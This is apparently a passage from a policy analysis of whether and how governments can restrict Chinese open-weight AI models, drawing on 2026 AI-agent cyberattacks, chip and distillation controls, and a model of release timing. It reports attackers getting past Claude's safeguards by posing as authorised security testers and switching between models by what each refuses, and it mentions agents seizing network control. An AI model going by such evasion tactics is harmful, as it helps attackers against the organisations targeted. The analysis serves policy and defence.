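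The attacker's identity is even less certain. In one session someone asked for help writing a résumé for a 26-year-old security researcher in Guangdong province. But the same person had first given a birth date in 2007, which would make them 19 at most. A man who answered the phone number in CrowdStrike's report told reporters that he knew nothing about it. CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. In early October the police were still considering whether the attacker was an individual or an organised group.

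If one person carried out the breaches, he fits the description of an opportunistic attacker fairly well. He seems to have had no particular plan for making money from the data, and he asked the AI where people sell such data. Withholding a model might stop someone like him. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China present the breaches as an early warning about Chinese models.

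The way he got the model weakens that argument. CrowdStrike thinks he probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller, so he would not have needed the weights himself. Some resellers run their own copies of open models, which they can do only because the weights are public. Others pass requests on to the developer's service, and in that case publishing the weights made no difference. He also had access to Grok, and ARTEX would have worked with other closed models. Without DeepSeek and GLM-5.3, he would probably have paid more and had more requests refused. The files can't show whether that would have stopped him or only delayed him by a few days.

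South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said that AI had made it possible to hack "with ease even without specialized skills". This is consistent with the NCSC's view that the tools offer nothing new to a typical attacker, because Lee and the NCSC are describing different people. An experienced intruder gains speed and volume from an AI agent, while a beginner may gain new abilities. Geller (2026), in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*, reports CrowdStrike's warning that low-skilled hackers are likely to become much more dangerous over the following 12 months.

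### Speed and old weaknesses

Kaspersky, a Russian security company, published the clearest timeline of an AI agent at work inside a victim's network. The attackers used CyberStrikeAI, another open-source framework, against schools or universities in several African and Latin American countries. According to Zorz, they broke in by hand, spent about a day looking around and then went quiet for two weeks. After they installed the agent, it secured its foothold and examined the machine within two minutes, then spent about five hours mapping the wider network. A few days later it moved to other machines, collected passwords and exported a database in less than an hour. The attackers controlled administrator accounts for the whole network three to four days after deploying the agent.

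A skilled human team could probably also do this in three or four days, but not while doing the same in many other places. The case is weaker evidence about open models, because the model ran from the attackers' server. The software on the victim's machines contained no AI and only carried out commands, so those machines alone would not show whose model had sent them. Kaspersky didn't name a group, but Chinese comments in the scripts and server restarts during business hours suggest Chinese-speaking operators, who may or may not work for a government.

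Another campaign supports the NCSC's remark about old weaknesses. Cimpanu (2026), in *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs*, describes an attacker who used six AI tools, each for a different task, to steal more than 50,000 passwords, keys and similar secrets from over 400 organisations. The attacker broke in through a software flaw that had been public since December 2025. Installing the fix protected an organisation from this method, whether or not the attacker used AI.

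At least one reported attack appears to be an exception to the NCSC's finding. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, whose volunteers warn organisations about security flaws, said that an autonomous agent using ARTEX had attacked the institute's network in September. According to Bot Mutiny, the institute said the agent went from first access to full control in 12 minutes and used two previously unknown flaws. The attack was not subtle, since the agent sent more than 450,000 requests.

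### TeamT5's count

In August TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, reported that hacking groups affiliated with the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. The groups used it for routine tasks and to develop malicious software. TeamT5's researchers could not always tell which model a group had used, according to *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), a Bloomberg story in the Deccan Chronicle. They said DeepSeek's models were popular with Chinese hackers because they perform well and users can customise them.

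The doubling is a before-and-after comparison, and AI is only one of the things that may have changed in between. The groups could have received more staff or more orders from Beijing. TeamT5, which counts only the attacks it detects, could also have become better at spotting them. Like CrowdStrike, it has a commercial interest in customers being worried. A doubling is still plausible given what Vapor Panda did with one server in 11 days, but the figure doesn't show that DeepSeek caused the increase, let alone that the publication of its weights did.

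Publishing the weights could matter most for customisation, because a group can retrain its own copy. However, a state-affiliated group in China might be able to get a copy of the weights from a Chinese developer even if nobody else could. These groups also use Western models, including ChatGPT and Claude Code, when they find them useful, according to BigGo ファイナンス's *中国系国家ハッカー、DeepSeek AI活用で攻撃量が倍増＝研究者* (2026), a Japanese summary of the findings.

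### Attacks that come to light

Investigators could describe the bank attacks and Vapor Panda's campaign in such detail because the attackers had left their own servers exposed. Attackers who make that mistake are probably not typical, and more careful attackers are missing from the record.

Unlike users of Claude or ChatGPT, people who run a downloaded model don't leave records with an AI company, so downloaded models may play a larger part in real attacks than the published cases suggest.

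Reports of AI-driven attacks could also overstate AI's share of all attacks, even while they understate the share of open models among the AI-driven ones. The NCSC says that the current frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, so attacks that use them may be discovered more often than quiet intrusions by skilled people.

### Attackers who used closed models

Several groups relied on closed models at least as much as on open ones. In October CrowdStrike described four previously unknown groups active between May and August. One worked in Chinese, one in Spanish and English, one in Russian and one in Indonesian. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike* (2026), a 21 October article summarising a WIRED report, states that the groups used mostly versions of Claude, along with some of DeepSeek's models. The group working in Spanish and English compromised at least 15 healthcare organisations in Argentina. It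 combined two Claude models with DeepSeek V4-Pro, using one agent to direct each attack and another to carry it out.

All four groups got past the safeguards, often by claiming to be doing authorised security testing. Even the Indonesian-speaking group, the least skilled of the four, broke into several government domains. These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's own tests, in which simple tricks never worked against safeguarded Claude models, although those tests may have involved newer models or different tricks. The groups also switched between models to take advantage of differences in what each would refuse. An open model is therefore useful even to an attacker who prefers Claude, because it can do tasks that Claude refuses.

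The Chinese-speaking group shows that a company's own restrictions may achieve little. It worked primarily with Claude Opus 4.8, which it reached through an intermediary in China, and had other AI tools to fall back on. Researchers at the security company Hunt.io found a similar combination in June, when they discovered 13 servers in Hong Kong belonging to Chinese attackers. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the attackers had used Claude Code and DeepSeek V4-Pro together against governments in Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan and against financial companies. Losing either the open model or the closed one would have left these attackers with at least one other tool.

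The four groups almost always used older models, partly because of cost. They didn't need the best ones because they were looking for ordinary security failings that the victims could have fixed. Two of these campaigns used DeepSeek V4-Pro, the weaker of the two open models that AISI tested in July. Attackers would still have it if future releases were restricted. They used GLM-5.3, the most capable open model at cyberattack, in only one of the cases described here, the attack on the South Korean banks, and even there they used DeepSeek for most of the work.

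## Which actors each kind of restriction reaches

Before an attacker can run a Chinese open-weight model, its developer has to obtain chips, train the model and publish the weights. Download sites then distribute copies, and hosting providers sell access. A government outside China can act at nearly all of these stages, though it cannot order a Chinese developer to keep its weights private. Its restrictions reach different people at each stage. Chip controls bind manufacturers and data centres, and a ban on business use binds companies that obey the law.

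### Chips

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China. These restrictions fall under the Export Administration Regulations, which cover American goods, software and technology anywhere in the world, as well as some foreign products made with American technology.

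Chip controls are expected to affect misuse indirectly, by delaying when open models reach a dangerous level of ability. A developer with fewer chips trains smaller models or takes longer to train large ones. Anthropic favours the controls partly because they hamper the training of models that American law cannot otherwise reach. The controls could also slow well-resourced attackers, which measures taken after a model is published are unlikely to do. Even a state agency can't download a model that hasn't been trained, although it may find a substitute.

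Until recently, Chinese developers could get around the controls by renting chips in other countries. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, cites a report that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had obtained advanced chips both directly and through data centres in Thailand, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. CTV News' *As AI grows more powerful, a US-China feud threatens safety efforts* reported that the Commerce Department was investigating whether Moonshot and other Chinese firms had broken the law.

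A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses the renting of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. About 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s reach that threshold. Data centres that work together as one system count as one, so a customer can't avoid the rule by splitting a training run across several small sites. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is a qualifying company with its headquarters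 in the United States.

This threshold is low enough to hinder training but far too high to affect most attackers. At ordinary efficiency, 750 H100s would take about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which an earlier American rule classed a model as advanced. But 18 H100s have enough memory to hold Kimi K3's weights, although a working service would need somewhat more. A criminal who rents that much hardware to run a downloaded copy is well below the threshold, even in China.

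There are early signs of delay. 陳's *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of a Reuters story, reports that Zhipu missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model of about three trillion parameters, and that the new rule could delay the release until 2027. People familiar with Moonshot's plans thought Kimi K4 might be delayed until mid-2027. It also reports that Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia computing in Indonesia, and that Nvidia asked its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four of the five newly restricted countries.

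Most of this comes from anonymous insiders, and a company that is running late has a reason to blame Washington. The rule also hasn't had its full effect yet, because data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The cancelled deal is better evidence than the forecasts because it is something Moonshot did. But 陳 reports that Moonshot has also rented more computing in Europe and plans to discuss training on Chinese chips. The rule applies in Europe too, but only when the supplier knows who the computing is for, so a customer could try to conceal its identity by renting through an intermediary.

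Sceptics point to the record before November. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that three years of escalating chip controls opened no lasting gap and that the gap narrowed instead. Analysts quoted in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) also thought the model exposed the limits of the controls. But if Moonshot depended on Nvidia chips abroad to develop Kimi K3, the model shows that the controls had a large hole and is poor evidence that chips don't matter. No one knows how capable Chinese models would be by now if their developers had been able to buy any chips they wanted.

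A better objection is that a chip shortage may delay the largest models more than the most dangerous ones. GLM-5.3 overtook Kimi K3 at carrying out cyberattacks within about a month, after Zhipu trained it to find vulnerabilities in controlled environments. On 23 November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model of about 750 billion parameters, roughly a quarter the size of Kimi K3. Zhipu says a new design makes it comparable to models of two to three trillion parameters. Even if Zhipu is exaggerating, a developer can evidently keep improving a model while it waits for the chips to train a bigger one.

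How long the shortage lasts depends partly on China's own chip industry. Chiu (2026) writes in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* that China's new lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, are not ready for production, but that American and allied companies are helping China develop them faster by continuing to provide servicing. Beijing has also made the shortage worse at times. After Washington approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200, Chinese officials discouraged laboratories from buying it because they wanted to increase demand for Chinese chips, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser.

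### Distillation

A developer can save on computing by distilling a stronger model. Outputs that include the stronger model's reasoning are the most useful to copy, because they show how to reach a result. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan described distillation as one way that Chinese laboratories cope with limited computing. Restrictions on chips and on distillation therefore reinforce each other, because each makes a developer depend more on what the other restricts.

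According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the US administration treats small-scale or authorised distillation as a normal part of AI development. It considers distillation theft when a company does it on an industrial scale through fraudulent accounts or in breach of the provider's terms.

Enforcement falls mainly to the American laboratories, which can see the requests. In September Anthropic said it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that looked like distillation, and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu among those responsible. It then changed its service to make copying harder. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a measure that stops users from editing a conversation's history, which limits their ability to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic also separated its older models more strictly from its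 newer ones.

The US government has mostly used pressure against distillation by Chinese developers. The State Department told American diplomats around the world to raise the issue with foreign governments, according to a cable discussed in a Fudan University analysis. The Treasury threatened sanctions. But by mid-October, the United States had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation.

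The laboratories' measures seem to be having some effect. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that increasingly effective defences against distillation had partly caused the delay to GLM-5.5. But 陳 also reports that Moonshot has begun to distil models from Google and Meta because Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become harder to copy. A laboratory that improves its defences may therefore only cause the copier to switch to a competitor's models. Flaws can also weaken the defences. Townsend (2026) reports in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that researchers found a way to move reasoning from one OpenAI model to another, which could have made distillation cheaper.

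Nobody has a good estimate of how much longer the capability gap would be without distillation. Anthropic thinks distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones but can't make them equal. Some of GLM-5.3's hacking skill came from practice, which a ban on distillation would not have prevented.

Closing fraudulent accounts could also hinder attackers. Like distillers, some attackers reach closed models through intermediaries, including one of the groups that CrowdStrike described in October. Stricter checks on resellers could deprive both distillers and attackers of a cheap route to American models. For attackers, that route is one of the main substitutes for an open model.

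### A possible side effect of chip controls

Chip controls may also have encouraged Chinese developers to work in the open. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, compared forks of language-model projects on GitHub around major American policy events. Forks are copies that developers make of a software project to use or change it. Weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States, a difference of about one fork per project every eight weeks. The difference was largest around export controls that directly limited access to advanced chips.

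After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also did relatively more work on compressing models, running them more efficiently and adapting them at low cost. All of this makes a published model easier to use on modest hardware, for both legitimate and malicious users.

Jin and colleagues present these findings as associations, and there are other explanations. The Chinese government was promoting open-source technology years before the controls, and interest in language models was growing quickly in China for unrelated reasons. Forks also measure what programmers do with software that is already public, which differs from a company's decision to publish its best weights.

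Still, a shortage of chips could plausibly lead companies to release model weights. Companies need chips to serve customers as well as to train models, and a company that can't serve many customers itself loses less by publishing the weights for others to run. If this is happening, chip controls delay dangerous models but also make developers more likely to release the weights. The evidence is too weak to say that the second effect cancels the first.

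### Publication and the rules on exports

American export law barely applies to model weights once they are public. The Export Administration Regulations do not cover "published" software and technology, as the National Law Review explains. They also mainly control what foreigners receive from the United States, whereas Chinese models come into the country from abroad. Just Security called it puzzling that officials had talked of using export controls to restrict what American companies obtain from other countries.

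The United States briefly had an export category for model weights. The Biden administration created it in January 2025, under the code ECCN 4E091, for models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Published weights were exempt. The rule also exempted any closed model trained with less computing than the most advanced published one, presumably because there is no point in guarding a closed model if people can download one about as good. The control also covered some weights produced abroad with American technology, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, but a Chinese developer could have escaped it by publishing. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally abolished the category in November 2026.

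Whether a model counts as published depends on whether its licence lets the public get it without restrictions on passing it on. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) also says that the answer depends on the terms, while *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, asserts that every open-weight model qualifies automatically. GLM-5.3 clearly qualifies because Zhipu used the MIT licence. Kimi K3's status is less clear. Moonshot's licence requires large companies to sign a separate agreement before they sell access to the model, but that restricts selling a service and does not obviously restrict sharing copies.

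The order of 12 June 2026 shows how much more power a government has over a closed model than over an open-weight one. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Officials cited a possible jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards, that affected the limits on cyberattack. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not verify its users' nationality in real time. Graylin and Rosenwasser call the order the first American export control on an AI model rather than on chips. By 1 July the government had reversed it.

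The order's legal basis may have been weak. A customer of a hosted model receives text and never the weights, so it isn't obvious that the company exports anything. The order was also blunt, since it shut out American hospitals and banks along with foreign hackers. But it took effect at once because a single company controlled all access to the models.

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model that customers anywhere could download and run themselves. Graylin and Rosenwasser see the release as a response to the order. Zhipu can't have trained the model in a day, but it could have chosen the release date or the advertising in response. The Commerce Department had no comparable way to withdraw GLM-5.2. No single company could switch it off, and Zhipu was already on the department's Entity List.

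### Zhipu on the Entity List

The United States put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, restricting exports to the company. The listing does not prohibit Americans from downloading or building on the models Zhipu has released since, because doing so sends nothing to the company.

The American coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have taken advantage of this by building Zhipu's models into their products, according to Just Security. Zhipu published GLM-5.3 in August, 19 months after the listing.

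The listing may have delayed GLM-5.3 or made it less capable by restricting Zhipu's access to American chips. But it didn't prevent Zhipu from training a model that could write advanced exploits, and it did nothing to limit who used the model afterwards. When Zhipu ran into trouble in November, insiders blamed the defences against distillation and the new rule on computing, both of which affect Chinese developers whether or not they are on the list.

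This is a reason to expect that the proposal to list DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms would do little about existing models. Listing them might make future training harder, especially for firms that still buy American equipment, but it would not affect people who already have DeepSeek's weights.

### Copies, download sites and hosts

The AI reporter Tony Peng, quoted in MacCarthy's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), says that published weights "are shared globally in minutes." People also compress them, retrain them and post the results under new names. Jin and colleagues found that the best retrained versions repeatedly matched or beat the developers' official releases on standard tests, particularly among small models. Someone who can't get the official copy may therefore find a retrained version that suits them better.

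In early 2023 Meta gave selected researchers the weights of LLaMA, its first major language model. Within about a week, someone had posted them for anyone to download over BitTorrent, which lets users send files directly to one another. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the model stayed in circulation. Meta had the legal right to its model and strongly wanted to control it, whereas a government that tried to remove a Chinese model would usually be acting against the developer's wishes.

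A government can still make copies harder to find and run. In the United States, the most promising legal tool is the Commerce Department's programme on information and communications technology and services (ICTS), which lets the department prohibit dealings in technology from companies controlled by a foreign adversary. According to Just Security, the department could use it to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or from sending requests to the developers' own services in China.

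The article gives two precedents. In June 2024 the department prohibited antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services. The equivalent for AI would be to prohibit one developer's models, such as Moonshot's. In January 2025 the department issued a broader rule for connected vehicles, which defined a category of technology and prohibited it from any supplier under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. A similar rule for AI could use test results to decide which models to prohibit and for which uses.

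A hosting rule could apply to three kinds of business, and would work better for some than for others. Download sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model's official page and block identical files, but they would find it harder to recognise a version that someone has retrained and renamed. An American order would not reach ModelScope, a similar site run by Alibaba, where Chinese developers also commonly publish.

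Hosting providers are easier to regulate because they choose which models to offer, but the effect of a sanction on them depends on the model's licence. A provider with annual revenue above $20 million needs an agreement with Moonshot before it can sell access to Kimi K3. If the Treasury banned Americans from doing business with Moonshot, large American providers could not lawfully make that agreement. The same sanction on Zhipu would do less, because the MIT licence lets providers sell access to GLM-5.3 without contacting the company.

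A prohibition is hardest to apply to companies that only rent out hardware, because their customers load whatever files they like and the companies don't normally know which models are running on their machines. To keep a prohibited model off those machines, the companies would have to check customers' identities or inspect their work, and many legitimate customers would object to having their work inspected.

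A rule that comes after publication has to deal with copies that already exist, so timing matters more than it does for most products. The developers of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 announced each model at least eleven days before its weights were due, so American hosts could have refused to carry either one from the first day if a rule and a test had been in place. But MacCarthy writes that the administration's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the government has not published the framework, so it is unclear which models it covers.

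A hosting ban would probably also be challenged in court. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. Model weights are different because people don't write them and can't read them. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. That seems sensible, because a court could otherwise strike the system down when the government most needed it.

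### Bans on use, sanctions and warnings

Most of the measures officials discussed in July would restrict a model's users or its developer's business. The table shows whom each measure would bind once a model is public, and includes a hosting ban for comparison.

| Measure | Legal basis in the US | Whom it binds | Direct effect on an attacker with no legitimate business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement ban | The government's power to choose what it buys | Agencies and their contractors | None |
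| Ban on business use | ICTS programme | Companies under US jurisdiction | None |
| Entity List | Export Administration Regulations | Anyone who supplies the developer with items under US control | None |
| Sanctions on the developer | International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Americans who deal with the developer, and in practice many foreign banks | May complicate payment for the developer's own service |
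| Import exclusion order | Tariff Act | Importers of goods that infringe American rights | None |
| Official warning | None needed | Nobody, though regulated companies tend to comply | None |
| Hosting ban | ICTS programme | Download sites and hosting providers under US jurisdiction | Fewer places to find or run the model |

Some of these restrictions would be hard to apply to a downloadable file. The Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions after declaring a national emergency, but Congress exempted "informational materials" from it. In 2020, federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. The developer of an open model, or a company that uses one, could make the same argument. The ICTS programme is based on the same act, so it might face the same challenge.

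Blocking imports looks even less promising. Just Security suggests that a company whose model a Chinese competitor has copied could ask the International Trade Commission to keep infringing items out of the country. But in *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the commission's power covers physical goods, not data sent electronically. So the commission could probably block imports of computers with Kimi K3 installed but not downloads of the model, unless Congress changes the law.

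Procurement bans are much easier to defend legally, since a government can refuse to buy almost anything. They can also affect what private customers use, because a software company that sells to the Pentagon may find it simpler to drop Chinese models from all its products than to keep two versions. Warnings can have a similar effect, because a bank is unlikely to ignore its regulator. Neither measure puts this pressure on criminals, who don't bid for federal contracts and aren't supervised by a regulator.

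### Would attackers ignore a ban?

The attacks of 2026 support Anthropic's argument that a business ban does nothing about misuse. Vapor Panda, a state-sponsored group, would not have stopped using DeepSeek because American companies had to. The person who attacked the South Korean banks probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller and had no business for a regulator to inspect. A ban on use by American companies would not have made the model more expensive or harder to find in either case.

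MacCarthy, in the best-known reply, compares this objection to the claim that gun control would disarm everyone except outlaws. He writes that governments have banned guns and made the public safer, and that they prohibit copyright infringement and child pornography even though some people ignore the law. He argues that an attacker would still need to download a prohibited model from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which an American ban can reach.

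Anthropic criticised a ban on use by American businesses, whereas MacCarthy's reply defends removing models from the sites and servers that supply them once the models have failed a safety assessment. It is quite possible that removal would be of some use against attackers even if a ban on business use would not.

Laws against illegal images are a closer comparison for restrictions on AI models than gun laws are, because images and models are both files. Somebody has to manufacture and transport every gun, and the police can seize it, whereas copying a model costs almost nothing and seizing one copy leaves the others untouched. Laws haven't eliminated illegal images, but they have driven them off mainstream websites, so a person has to look for them and take a legal risk, since possession is itself a crime. Making it a crime to possess an AI model that many businesses use for ordinary work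 would be a much more drastic step, and it would hardly deter someone who is already planning to break into a bank.

MacCarthy also says that a ban would make dangerous models as unattractive to ordinary companies and users as dark-web goods such as stolen credit cards and cyberattack tools. This is probably true of ordinary users, but attackers already buy these goods, so they would know where to look for banned models.

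Some opportunistic attackers, however, have no criminal contacts and little patience. Through a hosting provider, such a person can currently open an account, pay a few dollars and connect a model to an attack framework in an afternoon. If the major hosts dropped the model, they would have to find a copy, check that the file wasn't malicious, rent suitable hardware and get the software working. A competent engineer could do all of this, but some attackers would give up, and others would make mistakes that exposed them.

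The barrier would be highest for very large models such as Kimi K3, because an attacker who lost access to hosted copies would need to rent a cluster of expensive machines. Smaller models need less hardware, and as they improve, a restriction that relies on the difficulty of running large models becomes weaker. The lighter version of GLM-5.3 was already good enough for Anthropic's test attack on Chrome.

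The other weakness is that American rules would not reach offshore facilities and companies outside American jurisdiction, which MacCarthy concedes are the real enforcement problem. Chinese hosts could keep selling access worldwide, and the developers run their own services. Removing DeepSeek from every American host might not have affected the bank attacker, who seems to have been in China. Rules in Europe, Japan and other large markets would help, but a ban that covered most of the world's hosts would need China's cooperation. Beijing may have its own reasons to act, since in October it proposed export controls on some AI cyber tools, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

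Removal could make some attackers harder to catch, because those who moved to a private copy or a careless offshore host would escape a hosting provider's monitoring. The problem would grow with the share of attackers who moved instead of giving up, and there seems to be no good measurement of that share.

A ban on business use might indirectly make misuse harder. If American companies couldn't use Chinese models, American hosts would lose most of their lawful customers for those models and might stop offering them. A government can get that result more directly with a hosting ban, which could be limited to models that have done badly in safety tests. A general ban on business use would also cover the many Chinese models that are of little help to an attacker, and would burden the companies that rely on them.

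The case for removing a model from hosts is therefore strongest when the model is large, tests show it is dangerous before its weights are released, and no comparable model is already available. Kimi K3 met the first condition and arguably the second, but GLM-5.2 had already been public for more than a month and could do much of the same work. By the time Zhipu published GLM-5.3, an attacker who couldn't get it could use Kimi K3 instead.

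## When withholding a model delays defenders more than attackers

Restricting a dangerous model also keeps it from people who would use it to protect systems. If attackers can find a replacement and defenders can't, the restriction may do more harm than good. Commey modeled this argument mathematically, comparing ways of releasing or withholding an AI model by their effect on attackers and defenders. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones, but the equations show which facts the argument depends on.

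### The older debate about publication

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. OpenAI held back the largest version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews, and published the full weights 264 days after the announcement. In the meantime, two master's students at Brown University published a replication to show that an attacker could easily replicate the model too.

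Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, used this dispute to work out when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. Publication makes little difference to attackers who would have gained the knowledge anyway, or to those who couldn't apply it. It most helps the attackers in between, who have the skill to use a discovery but not to make it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the Goldilocks zone. Publishing a model's weights widens the zone to include people who couldn't afford to train the model themselves.

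The benefit to defenders depends on whether a fix exists and how cheaply it can reach everyone. A software company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically, so publishing a software flaw usually helps security once the company has had time to prepare. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system with one that had no master key.

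Once everyone has installed the patch for a published flaw, the flaw is useless to attackers, but they can still use a published model to find the next one. Defenders' ability to patch flaws therefore doesn't necessarily make cyberattack the kind of AI misuse where publishing a model does the least damage.

Shevlane and Dafoe also thought researchers should ignore the possibility that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They wanted researchers to ask what the whole field should do, since otherwise each could excuse a release by pointing to everyone else's. This advice is sensible for laboratories that might agree on a norm, but less useful to an American official deciding what to do about a Chinese model that is already online.

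*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposed six steps for estimating marginal risk. An analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the existing defences. The analyst next looks for evidence of the risk open models add, assesses how easily new defences could deal with it, and states the uncertainties. Six of the seven earlier studies examined in the paper left some of this out.

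Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws, and knew of no malicious user who had succeeded at this with an open model. That judgement dates from February 2024 and is now outdated. But it assumed that defenders would have better tools than attackers and would invest in using them, and that assumption still matters. The researchers also noted that their framework can't be used to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the benefits against the risk. Commey's equations add a way to do this.

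### Two rates and four policies

Commey imagines a developer that has finished a model useful for both attack and defence and must choose between four policies:

- controlled access, in which the developer keeps the weights;
- a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model and the developer publishes it later;
- immediate publication with safeguards;
- immediate publication with hardly any restrictions.

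While the developer withholds the model, well-resourced attackers and defenders both look for substitutes. Each group's chance of finding one stays constant over time, at a rate of λS for attackers and λD for defenders, so the average wait is one divided by the rate. With illustrative rates of 0.95 and 0.70 a year, attackers wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43 years.

Withholding then gives attackers more access to the capability over time than defenders. Commey proves that this happens exactly when λS is greater than λD. The calculation discounts the future, so earlier access counts for more. At the paper's discount rate of 0.35 a year, the attackers' advantage is equivalent to a little over two months of immediate access. This advantage is fairly small, and it is an average, so defenders could still get access first in any particular case.

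Defenders may be slower to get a restricted model because many of the quickest routes are illegal. A hospital won't steal weights or buy access from a reseller of stolen accounts. Some defenders also lack the money or connections to get a model legitimately. When Zhipu launched GLM-5.3, it argued that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too, according to Baptista and Chen.

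But a large bank that already pays for the best closed models may find a substitute faster than most attackers can. In Commey's example, with λS at 0.2 and λD at 1.5, release after a year adds nearly four times as much capability to attackers as to defenders. So the case for release is weaker where defenders already have access to good models.

### What release adds after a year

Commey calculates how much capability a model's release adds to a group at time t by multiplying the model's usefulness to the group, q, by the chance that the group would still lack a substitute, exp(−λt). The result is q·exp(−λt), which starts at q and shrinks towards zero over time. A group that would have found a substitute by time t anyway gains nothing from the release at that point.

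| Group | Rate (λ) | Usefulness (q) | Chance of having a substitute after one year | Capability that release adds at one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced attackers | 0.95 | 1.10 | 61% | 0.43 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 0.95 | 50% | 0.47 |
| Opportunistic attackers | about 0 | 1.10 | about 0% | about 1.10 |

The paper gives no usefulness figure for opportunistic attackers, so the table uses the one for well-resourced attackers. With a rate near zero, opportunistic attackers would hardly ever find a substitute, so they get nearly the full benefit of the release.

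The strongest case for restriction concerns opportunistic attackers. Between defenders and well-resourced attackers, release favors defenders only slightly, by less than 0.05. Suppose that a unit of capability prevents as much harm in defenders' hands as it causes in the hands of well-resourced attackers. Opportunistic attackers would then cancel the whole benefit of release if they did even 4% as much harm per unit. Even if states will get the capability anyway, it doesn't follow that opportunistic attackers will.

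The figure of 1.10 may be too high for two reasons. Some opportunistic attackers fall below the Goldilocks zone and couldn't do much with the model, although attack frameworks now automate much of the work. Others could find a substitute through a reseller, as the person who attacked the South Korean banks probably did. But if opportunistic attackers' average wait were two years, release would still add about 0.67 at one year, more than it adds to either of the other groups.

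The table also leaves out an advantage of release. Commey assumes that each defender becomes more productive as more take part, because different people look after different software. If the developer publishes the weights with safeguards, the defensive gain after a year rises from 0.47 to about 0.78 on the paper's baseline values. That would give defenders a clear lead over well-resourced attackers. However, the size of this effect is a guess, and extra users add protection only if they use the model for defence.

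In a simplified version where harm is proportional to capability, Commey derives a threshold for λS above which release is better than control. The threshold is ρθ/(1 − θ), where ρ is the discount rate. Here θ is the advantage control would have if well-resourced attackers could never find a substitute, as a fraction of the total harm these attackers would do if they had the capability from the start.

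If θ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.35, so release is better if attackers would find a substitute in less than about 2.9 years on average. If θ is 0.8, that average must be under nine months. If θ is 1 or more, no threshold exists, because opportunistic misuse or the permanent loss of control would do so much harm that withholding is better however quickly the well-resourced attackers find a substitute. If θ is zero or less, release is better even if they never find one.

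### Whether defenders can use a head start

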